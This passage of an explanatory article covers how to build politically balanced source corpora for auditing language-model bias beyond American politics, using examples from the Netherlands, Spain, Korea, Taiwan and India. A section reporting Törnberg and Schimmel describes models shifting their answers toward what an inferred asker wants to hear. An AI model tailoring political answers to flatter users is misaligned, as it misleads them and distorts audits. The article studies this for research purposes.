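# Building politically balanced source corpora for auditing AI model bias outside American politics

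## What is a politically balanced source corpus, and what does it test?

A politically balanced source corpus is a collection of material that covers the competing sides of a country's politics on comparable terms. It may hold news articles, party programmes, recorded votes or just a list of news outlets. Researchers use it to test whether an AI model treats the sides fairly. The auditor chooses the material, either to test the model with or to judge its answers against. Elsewhere in AI work, "corpus" often means the text a model is trained on.

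An audit is a systematic test of how a model, or a product built on one, behaves. *AI auditing* (2024) defines it more strictly as an assessment of a named target against stated expectations, carried out for accountability by people independent of the team that built the system. Companies also test their own models for political bias. Social scientists were running "audit studies" long before chatbots existed. In one kind of study, two applicants with matching documents but different ethnic backgrounds answer the same housing advertisement. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) traces algorithm audits to a 2014 proposal by Christian Sandvig and colleagues, who were inspired by those studies. The methods they proposed ranged from reading a system's code to having real or simulated users interact with it.

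Outside auditors rarely get a system's code, so most simulate what a user does and examine what the system returns, as *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) describes for social media. With a language model, that means sending it texts or questions and studying the answers. The auditor controls little except the input, and a poor choice of input can undermine the rest of the audit. Some evidence suggests that the input side of auditing deserves more attention than it gets. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits that estimated how differently a model treated two groups. More queries and computing power helped more than access to the model's internals. The simulations used small artificial classifiers with no political content, so the result is only suggestive for political audits.

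Political bias in a model is a systematic difference in how it treats political sides, measured against a stated idea of fair treatment. Chatbots choose their words partly by chance, so one lopsided answer proves little, and an auditor needs many. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, take neutrality to mean not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no system can fully achieve it. One of their reasons is that the spectrum has no neutral point, because the moderate views between left and right are a political position too. If so, an auditor cannot measure a model's distance from neutrality itself, and has to choose and state a reference point, meaning a distribution to treat as unbiased. Suppose a party with 4% of the vote gets one sentence in a 25-sentence answer about an election. That is exactly right if the reference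 point is space in proportion to votes, but it probably under-represents the party seriously if the reference point is equal space for every party.

Auditors also differ on what kind of treatment to compare. A language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of a text, and Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, define a fair model as one that predicts the texts of all parties equally well. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, test which parties a model votes with when it has to vote on real parliamentary motions. They also test for entity bias, where changing only a name in the text changes the output. A model could translate every party's speeches equally well and still vote with the same party every time, so calling a model biased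 means little unless the auditor says which kind of treatment was tested.

### Four uses of a corpus

- A corpus can supply texts for the model to summarise, translate or judge. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, had three web browsers with built-in AI summarise 13,777 articles from 15 American outlets, five of them left-leaning, five centrist and five right-leaning.
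- It can serve as a yardstick of party positions. Chen and colleagues had models vote for or against 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament and compared the answers with the recorded votes of 15 parties.
- It can be the pool for retrieval, the step in which an AI system fetches documents and bases its answer on them. An auditor might load a system with equal numbers of articles from government and opposition newspapers, then count whose claims reach the answer.
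- It can be a list of outlets with slant labels, marks such as "left" or "centre-right", for scoring citations. An auditor might put 500 questions about Polish politics to a chatbot with web search, look up every outlet it cites, and count the citations by label.

An unbalanced corpus distorts an audit in different ways depending on how it is used. Opposition parties table many motions that the governing parties vote down. If the corpus is used as a yardstick and consists mostly of such motions, a model with a mild habit of answering "for" to everything will look like an opposition supporter. If a retrieval pool has nine pro-government articles for every critical one, a search step that picked at random would give the model roughly the same ratio, and the slant in the answer would come from the auditor's choice of articles. The problem with a list of outlets is usually what it leaves out.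 If small opposition websites are missing, the chatbot may cite them often, but the audit won't count those citations.

### A bias that lies in the sample

An invented example shows the most common trap in the first use. A country has two political camps, Blue and Orange. An auditor wants to know whether a model's summaries treat them alike, and collects Blue articles from tabloids (popular papers with short, dramatic stories) and Orange articles from broadsheets (papers with longer, more restrained stories). Each tabloid article contains ten strong phrases, with words like "fury" and "betrayal", and each broadsheet article contains two. The model has no political preference and cuts strong language by half in every article.

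| Articles | Strong phrases in the original | In the summary | Removed | In the auditor's sample? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, tabloid | 10 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Orange, broadsheet | 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Blue, broadsheet | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Orange, tabloid | 10 | 5 | 5 | No |

The auditor sees only the first two rows and reports that the model removes five times as much force from Blue's case as from Orange's. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion is false because all four rows show that the gap follows the type of newspaper, not the camp. The auditor can avoid this error by collecting both types of paper from both camps and comparing tabloid with tabloid.

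Using percentages would have solved this problem for this model, since it removed 50% in every row. But percentages would mislead the auditor about another model whose summaries are also unaffected by politics but always contain two strong phrases. That model removes 80% of the strong language from the Blue tabloids and none from the Orange broadsheets. A better formula can correct for a bad sample only when the auditor already knows how the model behaves, which is what the audit is meant to find out.

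The contrast between the two kinds of paper is fairly realistic for wording, but less clear in readers' reactions. Alsaiari (2025), in *A Corpus-Based Study of Evaluative Adjectives in Institutional Editorials*, examined 325 editorials from British newspapers and found that tabloids dramatise and exaggerate, while broadsheets judge in a more guarded and impersonal way. Alsaiari divided the texts by style as well as political orientation, which the invented auditor did not do. *iNews* (2025) compared people's emotional reactions to news from the two kinds of outlet and found no significant difference in how pleasant or unpleasant they were. If anything, the broadsheets stirred readers slightly more. An auditor who matches texts on "emotion" therefore has to decide whether that means the wording or its effect on readers. The softening is also a simplification, since language models added emotional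 language when they revised people's essays in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026).

Real audits have the same problem in less obvious forms. Lerner and Yvon found that the parties' texts in their collections differed greatly in length. A longer text gives the model more context, which makes each further character easier to predict, so a party with longer texts would have looked favoured on their measure for that reason alone. They dealt with this through stratified sampling, choosing texts so that each party had a similar spread of lengths.

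Xia and colleagues found a version of this problem that is harder to fix. Their summaries seemed to handle criticism of the two American parties differently, so they read 20 of the original articles. Criticism of Republicans tended to fill the whole article. Criticism of Democrats was more often a side theme in an article that praised Republicans, and summaries drop side themes first. The full collection is consistent with this explanation, since 27% of the articles critical of Democrats also favoured Republicans, while 14% of those critical of Republicans also favoured Democrats. But 20 articles is a small sample, and the researchers still suspected one of the browsers of bias. The source material explains part of the gap, but nobody has measured how much.

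Matching can also make a corpus less representative, because style and politics are sometimes linked in the press itself. *Publishing patterns reflect political polarization in news media* (2021) found that right-leaning outlets used more emotional words, and more absolute ones such as "always" and "never", than centre and left-leaning outlets did. An auditor who matches the two sides on tone will therefore select articles that are untypical of at least one of them. A matched sample tests whether a model treats similar texts alike, while an unmatched one tests how it treats each side's press as people actually read it. Both tests are reasonable, but an auditor can't infer the result of one from the other.

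### Naming the sides when there are more than two

So far we have assumed that the auditor knows what the political sides are. In the United States, an auditor can mostly identify them using the two parties and a single scale from liberal to conservative. Elsewhere, an auditor needs a few more tools, most of them from political science.

Researchers use the left-right scale to order parties or views along a single line. Today the scale mostly concerns economic policy, such as taxes, redistribution and the role of the state, but its meaning varies by country. Many researchers therefore add a second scale, GAL-TAN, which runs from green, alternative and libertarian to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist. It covers issues such as immigration, civil liberties and cultural values.

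A party's position on the economic scale does not determine its position on the cultural one. In *The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on political party positioning in Europe*, Rovny, Polk and colleagues (2025) count Poland's PiS and Hungary's Fidesz among the radical right but describe both as economically left-leaning. Germany's Bündnis Sahra Wagenknecht, which split from an established left party, can be seen as a far-left party with far-right positions on culture. A newspaper close to PiS could fairly be labelled "right" on the cultural scale and "left" on the economic one.

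Those placements come from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey (CHES), in which political scientists rate parties on set scales. The survey began in 1999 with 14 West European countries. In the 2024 wave, 609 specialists placed 279 parties in 31 countries: every EU member except Luxembourg, plus Iceland, Norway, Switzerland, Turkey and the United Kingdom. *Machine Learning and Statistical Approaches to Measuring Similarity of Political Parties* (2023) explains that the experts separately rate a party's overall ideological stance, its economic stance and its views on social and cultural values. In an audit that relies on CHES, "left-right" may mean either of the first two, and the auditor should say which. The other main way to place parties is to hand-code their election manifestos, sentence by sentence. *How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (2026) notes that both methods are expensive and that new data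 come out only in waves, so a party founded after the latest wave has no score.

To compare countries, researchers sort parties into party families, groups with a shared tradition such as social democrats, Christian democrats, greens or nationalists. These families are useful but less precise than they look. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) merged ten of them into five broader groups and placed regionalist and confessional (religious) parties with the radical right. A left-wing party that campaigns for its region's independence therefore counts as radical right if its family is "regionalist". Rovny and colleagues themselves advise researchers to check the family coding of the parties they care about and to make their own choices where it does not suit the question.

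Coalition government adds another complication. Where no party wins a majority, several usually govern together, sometimes across the left-right line, as Germany's Christian Democrats and Social Democrats have done more than once. An outlet can then be pro-government without being right-wing, or right-wing without being pro-government. Coalition partners also tend to vote together on matters they disagree about, which makes their voting records a less reliable guide to what each believes. CPDS's *Codebook* (2025), the guide to a comparative data set on politics, helps with classification by listing which governing parties are classed as left, centre or right and assigning the parties in parliament to families.

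Finally, many countries have large broadcasters with ties to the state, but "state media" covers very different cases. The public funds the BBC in Britain and ARD in Germany, and rules protect their editors from ministers, with more or less success. China's CCTV answers to the ruling party. An auditor who labels all three "state" treats the BBC and ARD as government mouthpieces. Labelling them all "centre", because none belongs to an opposition camp, treats CCTV as politically neutral. The label also needs a date, since a new government can tighten or loosen its hold on a broadcaster within months.

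## How far do current bias tests depend on American politics?

An auditor working on another country will probably start with existing tests. The obvious candidates are the tests OpenAI and Anthropic run on their own models, and the Political Compass, an online quiz researchers have given to chatbots for years. The questions in the two companies' tests depend heavily on American politics, but the marking criteria depend on it much less. The Political Compass has no particular tie to American parties, but its midpoint may not match the centre of any country's politics.

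### What the tests contain

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a set of about 500 prompts on 100 topics. OpenAI took the topics from the platforms of the major US parties and from culturally salient issues such as gender roles and parenting. It wrote five prompts on each topic, labelled "liberal charged", "liberal neutral", "neutral", "conservative neutral" and "conservative charged". On border policy, the liberal charged prompt is an attack on "racist border militarization", the conservative charged one is a complaint about an invasion, and the neutral one is a question about security, humanitarian concerns and the economy.

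A second model, GPT-5 thinking, then scores the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1. It looks for five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than another, and refusing to answer without a valid reason. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors, the worst of which, o3, scored 0.138. The models were least objective when answering strongly charged liberal prompts. OpenAI excluded web search because separate systems find and select the sources, so the test can't show which outlets ChatGPT tends to cite. Most of the ready-made outlet ratings that could be used to study this are also American.

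Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests a model with pairs of requests that approach one topic from opposing sides, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and nine types of task, including persuasive essays, stories and jokes. A Claude model checks whether the two answers are equally helpful and thorough, which gives the main score, even-handedness. This grader also records whether the answers acknowledge opposing views and whether the tested model refused. Anthropic published the prompts and grading instructions, so outsiders can adapt them. It says it concentrated on current US politics and did not assess performance in international contexts.

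In that first round, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. The 2026 scores are mostly higher:

- In April, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gave 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.
- In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gave 98.3% for Mythos 5.1, against 94.9% for Mythos 5. Both ran without the standing instructions that Claude receives on Anthropic's own website.
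- In October, Anthropic announced 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). This machine-run news site found no pair count, grader or margin of error for that run.

These figures don't form a clean trend because the 2025 Claude scores include the standing instructions and the September ones do not. Scores this close to the maximum also make it hard to tell good models apart, and they don't measure bias on Polish or Indian politics. For the September card, Anthropic used the same 1,350 pairs and described no equivalent for another country. Its April tests checked whether questions about elections around the world prompt Claude to search the web, but the results it published are for the US midterms.

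The Political Compass scores agreement or disagreement with 62 statements on two axes, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, coded every statement by hand. Agreeing counts as right-wing for 36 statements and left-wing for 20, and the other six have no political direction. On a scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right), someone who mildly agrees with everything therefore scores (36 − 20) / 62, or about 0.26. The six models they tested scored between −1.23 and −0.42, so a habit of agreeing cannot explain the models' left-wing scores.

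The meaning of "left" here is less clear. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) observes that nobody has argued that the zero point of such a test is neutral. A model at zero could be to the right of most parties in one parliament and to the left of most in another. The language of the questions may also shift the score.

### Rewriting the ladder for fifteen parties

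The Dutch parliament, where Chen and colleagues compared models with 15 parties, is a good test case for OpenAI's ladder. On immigration, the two ends are easy to write, with one angry prompt about cruelty to refugees and another about open borders. But the label "liberal" is confusing, because the VVD, a large Dutch party that calls itself liberal, sits right of centre. Using "left" and "right" instead avoids that confusion, but the order of the parties still changes with the topic. A free-market party may want fewer refugees and more foreign workers, while a socialist party wants the reverse. A Christian party may be generous to refugees and conservative about the family. A "right charged" prompt would therefore express the views of different parties on different topics.

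This can hide a bias completely. Suppose a model treats the Christian party's views worse than everyone else's, and its bias score rises by 0.1 whenever a prompt expresses them. If those views fall on the left of the ladder for half the topics and on the right for the other half, the average score rises equally on both sides. An auditor who compares left with right will find no gap and report that the model is even-handed.

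An auditor could instead write charged and mild prompts for each party. OpenAI's five prompts amount to a charged and a mild version for each of two sides, plus a neutral one. With *n* parties, the same design requires 2*n* + 1 prompts per topic, and the auditor has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of parties to compare.

| Parties | Prompts per topic | Prompts for 100 topics | Pairs of parties |
|---|---|---|---|
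| 2 | 5 | 500 | 1 |
| 10 | 21 | 2,100 | 45 |
| 15 | 31 | 3,100 | 105 |

Filling the rungs with positions that parties actually hold is harder than running 3,100 prompts, because many parties have little to say on many topics. *Polistemics* (2026), which tests how models convey party positions to voters in Germany and the Netherlands, could score Germany's BSW on only 17 of 38 statements because the rest came without a rationale. If the auditor writes the missing prompts, the test partly measures how the model treats opinions the auditor made up.

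A more promising fix is to drop the parties and define the sides separately for each issue. Stray and colleagues did this for 20 American issues. For each one, they chose a single survey question, such as whether abortion should be legal, and collected Reddit posts ranging from "strongly for" to "strongly against". The scale still has five levels, and nobody has to decide which party is conservative. They then had 7,434 people rate the models' answers. They call an answer neutral if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's, and if, among all such answers, it comes closest to equal approval from both sides.

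Stray and colleagues argue that this definition works in any political system and extends to more than two groups. That seems right mathematically, but all their participants were in the United States. The for-or-against question can also lead an auditor to treat bitter opponents as one side. In a region where some voters want independence, some want more autonomy and some want no change, supporters of independence and of the status quo may both answer "against" when asked about autonomy.

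### Does conduct carry over where prompts do not?

OpenAI is more optimistic about its own framework. It reports that "the primary axes of bias are consistent across regions", and takes this to suggest that the framework generalises globally. In its post, OpenAI cites only "early results" as evidence, without naming the regions or languages or giving the number of prompts or any scores. It also doesn't say whether "consistent" means that the same kinds of biased behaviour appear in every region or that they appear equally often.

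The claim may still be largely right. All five axes describe a model's conduct, and standards for conduct vary less between countries than policy does. A model that writes three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other is treating them unequally, whether the user is in Ghana or Ohio. A model that lectures its users or presents an opinion as its own is also at fault in both places. On this view, an auditor outside the United States has to replace the prompts but can keep most of the marking scheme.

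Conduct criteria can be applied to more than two parties. *Polistemics* (2026) scored models' conduct party by party, and the scores for the German parties were all between 94% and 99% when the models had good information. The gaps grew when the information was missing, vague or contradictory. The average gap between the best- and worst-treated party was 4.7 percentage points for the GPT model, 8.3 for Claude and 11.9 for Qwen. In the worst case, with the information absent, Qwen's score for the left-wing party Die Linke was 28 points below those for the other parties.

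*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) uses paired prompts to test for bias between countries. Each pair describes the same invented violation of international law with the aggressor and the victim swapped. The researchers ran 5,600 pairs on seven open-weight models, using fictional countries and countries without recent conflicts as controls because two long answers always differ somewhat. On a scale from 0 to 15, every model treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than the controls, by between 0.5 and 2.1 points. This is good evidence that the method transfers to sides other than Democrats and Republicans. It is weaker evidence about domestic politics, where the sides are parties and an auditor can't swap their names without making the text absurd.

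There are two reasons not to adopt OpenAI's marking scheme unchanged. First, OpenAI derived its five axes from patterns in answers to its own, largely American prompts, so it could easily have missed a kind of bias that matters mostly elsewhere. Second, the party gaps in *Polistemics* came mainly from how faithfully models reported the material and how well they handled uncertainty, and little from impartiality in the narrow sense. But none of the five axes directly covers a model that confidently invents a small party's position because it knows too little about the party.

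The other reason is that "one-sided coverage" has no meaning until somebody lists the sides. A grader that expects a left view and a right view will pass an answer on Dutch farm policy that contains both, even if the answer leaves out the farmers' own party. Graders sometimes disagree even about American politics. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the same verdict on even-handedness for 92% of the American pairs they both marked. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. An auditor abroad would have to repeat such checks on graders with people who know the country.

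The newest tests still focus mainly on American politics. Stray and colleagues note that the evaluations by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all consider only the American liberal-conservative divide. *NewsBench* (2026) defines neutrality more carefully, with separate standards for factual questions, loaded questions and requests to argue one side. It also covers only the US left and right for now, but its developers plan to add other divides, such as globalist against anti-globalist.

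### The same model, measured differently

Replacing American questions with local ones doesn't by itself produce a stable result. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave models two tests based on Swiss politics. The first used Smartvote, a voting advice application, which is an online questionnaire that compares a voter's answers with those of parties or candidates. Barmettler compared 66 models' answers with those of 184 members of parliament. For the second, he asked nine leading models to vote on 48 real referenda from 2021 to 2026, and compared the votes of the eight that answered often enough with the recommendations of six parties.

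On Smartvote, the models' answers agreed most with the left and least with the right. The average correlation between a party's left-to-right position and a model's agreement with it was −0.77, where −1 would mean that agreement falls with every step to the right. On the referenda, the average was +0.34, and the correlation was higher than on Smartvote for all eight models. Five of the models agreed most with the centrist party Die Mitte on the referenda.

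Barmettler's most interesting explanation is that models become more cautious when given a specific bill, which has little to do with ideology. Left-wing parties recommend "yes" more often because they want more change, so a more cautious model will agree with them less often, regardless of its political leaning. Grok 4.20 voted "no" on 94% of the referenda and Mistral Large on 83%, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals.

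The shift is convincing, but its cause is not settled. One possible cause is that Smartvote has four possible answers and a referendum only two, although Barmettler argues that this could not reverse the order of the parties. A bigger worry is that GPT-5.4, which matched the Swiss public's vote in 47 of 48 cases, may have memorised some of the results. Barmettler holds that memorisation would not explain the move towards the centre, but a model that repeated the results would agree most with the parties that win most often, which in Switzerland tend to be in the centre. The models did no significantly worse on votes held after their release, which is evidence against memorisation, but there were few such votes.

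A model's answers also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel put the same questions to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and changed only a sentence about the asker. They collected 30,990 responses. When the asker gave no identity, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of 500 survey questions that divide Americans by party. This share fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican and rose only to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

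Part of that asymmetry is a ceiling effect, since a model that already gives the Democratic answer to three questions in four has little room to move further left. But Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer the person wanted to hear. With no identity given, the models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time. When asked to describe the likely asker, they nearly always named a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. The models' apparent opinions may therefore partly reflect what they predict such a person wants to hear. The models do lean left under ordinary test conditions, but that lean is a poor predictor of what a conservative user will see.

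Törnberg and Schimmel leave open whether this happens outside the American party system. An auditor elsewhere can test for it, but with more work. In the United States, three runs are enough, one without an identity and one for each party. A country with ten parties requires eleven. The auditor should also ask the model who is likely to be asking the questions, since a formal questionnaire in Hungarian may suggest a quite different person from one in English.

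## Which political divides must a test set cover in different countries?

An auditor preparing a test for another country has to find out what its parties disagree about before collecting any texts. In some countries the bitterest dispute is about something other than left against right, though that divide is a sensible first guess.

### Do left and right mean the same thing everywhere?

The classic evidence is a 1993 survey of 343 political scholars, reported in Huber and Inglehart (1995), *Expert Interpretations of Party Space and Party Locations in 42 Societies*. Huber and Inglehart used the answers to study how each country used the words "left" and "right", which issues defined the two sides, and whether there was a second, unrelated line of conflict. They found a left-right dimension in most of the 42 countries, but its meaning depended on political and economic conditions. The experts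 placed two parties for the United States, eight for Spain and thirteen for Ukraine, according to Party Facts (2014), a database that links data sets on parties. With about eight experts per country, the survey is better evidence for the general pattern than for the position of any one party.

*The Meaning of Left-Right in Latin America* (Wiesehomeier, 2010) reports a survey of 18 countries in which specialists placed parties and presidents on scales from 1 (left) to 20 (right). Tabaré Vázquez of Uruguay and Nicanor Duarte of Paraguay scored almost the same on deregulation and privatisation (6.6 and 6.7) and fairly similarly on issues such as abortion and divorce (12.6 and 14.7). But on the general left-right scale, Vázquez scored 6.6 and Duarte 14.4. An auditor who used Vázquez's speeches as "left" texts and Duarte's as "right" texts would be comparing two politicians with rather similar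 policies.

Reputation may explain part of this. McDonald, Mendes and Kim (2006), in *Cross-temporal and cross-national comparisons of party left-right positions*, found that in Western countries, experts' left-right scores add little to what you could guess from a party's family. Duarte's Colorado Party had supported a right-wing dictatorship for decades, and the specialists may have had that in mind.

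Expert scores of parties' economic positions are more comparable across countries than scores on the general left–right scale. *A Global Scale of Economic Left–Right Party Positions* (de la Cerda, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) combines economic placements from Europe, Latin America, Australia, Israel, Canada and the United States. All the experts also placed the same invented parties from short descriptions, called anchoring vignettes, to test whether experts in different countries give the same policies the same score. The differences were statistically significant but small, and the corrected scores correlated with the raw ones at 0.992. Specialists in these places therefore seem to agree on what is economically left, and to disagree mainly on what else counts as left or right. An auditor can compare countries on the economic scale with some confidence, but not on the general one.

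A second scale would be unnecessary if people with right-wing economic views nearly always had right-wing cultural views too. Malka, Lelkes and Soto (2017) tested this in *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?*, using World Values Survey data from 325,802 respondents in 99 nations, collected between 1989 and 2014. They correlated three cultural attitudes with two economic ones within each nation. The table gives the share of nations in which each correlation was significantly positive or negative.

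| Cultural attitude | Economic attitude | Right goes with right | Right goes with left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual morality | Social welfare | 15.3% | 37.8% |
| Sexual morality | Business ownership | 20.8% | 35.4% |
| Immigration | Social welfare | 11.1% | 46.9% |
| Immigration | Business ownership | 7.4% | 58.0% |
| Women's role at work | Social welfare | 12.2% | 36.7% |
| Women's role at work | Business ownership | 8.2% | 34.0% |

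In the United States, cultural and free-market conservatism typically go together. Worldwide, it is more common for people to want both traditional norms and economic protection by the state. This pattern is clearest in formerly communist countries. In 84% of them, opposition to immigration went with support for state ownership, and none showed the reverse.

These correlations are weak, however, with averages between −0.013 and −0.058, so knowing someone's view of immigration barely helps predict their view of state ownership. Several of the attitudes were also measured with a single survey question, which makes any correlation look weaker than it is but can't explain why so many are negative.

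The findings also concern the public, whose views differ from those of parties. Among politically engaged people in richer countries, the relationship was flat or slightly positive, and Malka and colleagues note that elites in many countries organise their views from left to right. An auditor who collects only manifestos and newspaper columns may therefore miss the common combination of left-wing economic views and conservative cultural ones. Earlier research that they cite found that no party in Western Europe represented voters with these views, though some radical-right parties have since moved left on economics to attract them. Otjes, Katsanidou and Zivkovic, in *From Class Conflict to Culture War?*, also report that scholars see "left" and "right" taking on a more cultural meaning in Europe, so an old label may no longer describe the same dispute.

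### Two scales at once: the Netherlands

Dutch parties combine economic and cultural views in more ways than a single left-right scale can show. D66 is progressive on family and identity and fairly friendly to markets. The PVV, led by Geert Wilders, is far to the right on immigration and Islam but campaigns for lower healthcare costs for patients. The Socialist Party wants a larger welfare state and less labour migration. The Netherlands is an extreme case of a general trend. Lachat's *Two dimensions in one?* observes that cultural conflict has become more prominent in Western democracies, and economic conflict relatively less so.

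Suppose an auditor scores parties from 0 (left) to 10 (right) on economics and on culture, then averages the two scores. A party that scores 2 on economics and 8 on culture averages 5, and so does a party that scores 8 on economics and 2 on culture. The auditor would class both as centrist, even though they are far apart on both scales.

A left-right average can also hide a bias. A model might treat culturally progressive texts 10 points better than conservative ones, and free-market texts 10 points better than texts in favour of redistribution. A conventional left-wing party would gain 10 points from its cultural views and a conventional right-wing party would gain 10 from its economic views, so an auditor who compared left with right would find no difference. But if the effects add together, a free-market progressive party would gain 20 points and a culturally conservative party that favours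 redistribution would gain none.

A Dutch corpus needs texts on economic and cultural issues from all four combinations of left and right on the two scales, with a separate label for each scale. It also needs parties built around a single concern, such as the farmers' party BBB and the Party for the Animals, because an auditor who picks the clearest examples of left and right will probably leave them out.

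### Territorial parties: Spain

In Spain, a test set balanced only between left and right would miss the dispute over how much power the regions should have and whether some should be able to leave. Catalonia and the Basque Country have nationalist parties on both the economic left and right. ERC and Junts both want an independent Catalonia, but ERC is on the left and Junts is on the centre-right. The Basque parties EH Bildu and PNV are divided in much the same way. By contrast, the radical-right party Vox wants to abolish the regional governments.

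McDonald and colleagues show how little the left-right scale captures of parties' differences on decentralisation. They analysed 79 parties in 17 Western countries, including Spain, and calculated how strongly positions in different policy areas were associated with left and right. The association was 0.90 for the market economy and 0.30 for decentralisation. Squaring these figures shows that the left-right scale accounts for 81% of the differences between parties on the market economy, but only 9% on decentralisation.

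The four nationalist parties let an auditor separate the two divides. If a model treats ERC worse than the Socialists, and Junts worse than the conservative PP, by about the same amount, the cause is probably a bias against supporters of independence. With only ERC in the corpus, the auditor couldn't tell this from a bias against the left. The texts should cover issues that show the territorial divide, such as an independence referendum, regional finance and the language of schooling, because a model that treats every supporter of independence as an extremist could still pass an audit based only on speeches about taxes.

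### Policy towards a neighbour: South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea's progressives and conservatives disagree about taxes and trade unions, as such parties do elsewhere, but they also disagree about North Korea. Progressives generally prefer talks and exchanges, while conservatives prefer military pressure and a close alliance with the United States. The usual labels classify the South Korean parties correctly, but an auditor who translates American topics will leave out one of their most important disagreements.

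The labels "left" and "right" are of little use in Taiwan, where the DPP and the Kuomintang disagree mainly about relations with China and much less about economic policy. A Taiwanese corpus needs texts on the island's status, trade across the strait and defence spending, including some from the smaller Taiwan People's Party. An auditor who used only texts on welfare and taxes would find the two main parties similar and could easily mistake that similarity for a lack of bias in the model.

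Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Polar*, built a test for South Korea and the United States that uses the same axes and categories for both countries but different topics. The economic axis covers the market economy, trade and energy, labour, and the welfare state. The sociocultural axis covers law and order, gender and minorities, international relations, and defence. Under defence, the American topics include counterterrorism and Middle East security, while the Korean ones include joint exercises with the US military and the National Security Act, a law against supporting North Korea. Most of the material comes from the Manifesto Project, a database of hand-coded manifestos, and the rest comes from press releases, policy briefs and news articles.

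Each item has a neutral sentence opening and three possible continuations. One American item opens with what a modern labour framework should do. The left-wing continuation is about raising wages and restoring the right to organise, the right-wing one is about more flexible labour laws, and the third is an irrelevant one about labelling storage boxes. The researchers removed politicians' names and party slogans so that the items would test policies rather than reputations. They wrote 1,004 American and 1,009 Korean items and translated each into the other language, making 4,026 in total.

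The study measured which continuation had the highest probability under each model, adjusted for length, rather than asking the models questions. The position score is the share of items on which the right-wing or conservative continuation was more probable minus the share on which the left-wing or progressive one was. A score of −0.36 therefore means that the left option was more probable in 68% of cases and the right option in 32%. The method needs access to a model's probabilities, so all 38 models were open-weight, including Llama 3, Qwen3, Mistral and 15 Korean-specialised models such as EXAONE 4.0 and Solar. The results don't directly apply to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

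| Original-language items | Economic scores | Sociocultural scores |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −0.36 to −0.03 | −0.23 to −0.05 |
| South Korea | −0.15 to 0.16 | −0.10 to 0.10 |

Every model leaned left on both American axes, but on Korean content they were spread around zero. An auditor who tested only American content and assumed the same lean on Korean content would have been wrong about many of the models.

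A model can have an average score near zero and still be biased on individual issues. On Korean items, the models averaged 0.18 (right-leaning) on the market economy and −0.16 (left-leaning) on labour. The mean is 0.01, which looks neutral. Kim and colleagues avoid this cancellation in their separate neutrality measure by calculating it for each category before averaging. But their sociocultural axis still combines policy towards North Korea with same-sex relationships and police powers, so a Korean auditor should separately report the categories that cover North Korea.

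It is also unclear whether the models are balanced on Korean politics or have just learned less about it. The irrelevant continuation was included to detect incompetent models, and most models passed. But a model can identify storage boxes as irrelevant to security policy without having learned what Koreans disagree about. The Korean-specialised models differed from the global ones by an average of 0.03 per category on American items and 0.10 on Korean ones, so local training seems to matter. The language of the items also shifted the scores.

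### Religion, caste and ethnicity: India, Israel and Kenya

Indian parties compete over the place of Hinduism in public life, over caste, and over the interests of particular states. An Indian corpus needs texts from the Hindu-nationalist BJP and its secular rivals, from parties with a lower-caste base, such as the Samajwadi Party and the BSP, and from regional parties such as Tamil Nadu's DMK. It should cover quotas for disadvantaged castes in universities and government jobs, religious conversion, and the status of Hindi. A test set built around a left-right divide might include the BJP and the communists but miss caste.

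*Beyond Western Politics* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), the best-known attempt to extend this kind of test to India, has that gap. The paper comes from Enkrypt AI, a company that sells AI security products. It introduces two sets of 440 prompts about the United States and India. Each prompt contains two sentences that are identical except for the name of a leader or party, and the model has to say which is more plausible. NeutQA-440 uses ordinary descriptions, such as "administrative prowess" and "policy blunders". AdverQA-440 uses extreme ones, such as ending poverty within a single term or rigging a national election.

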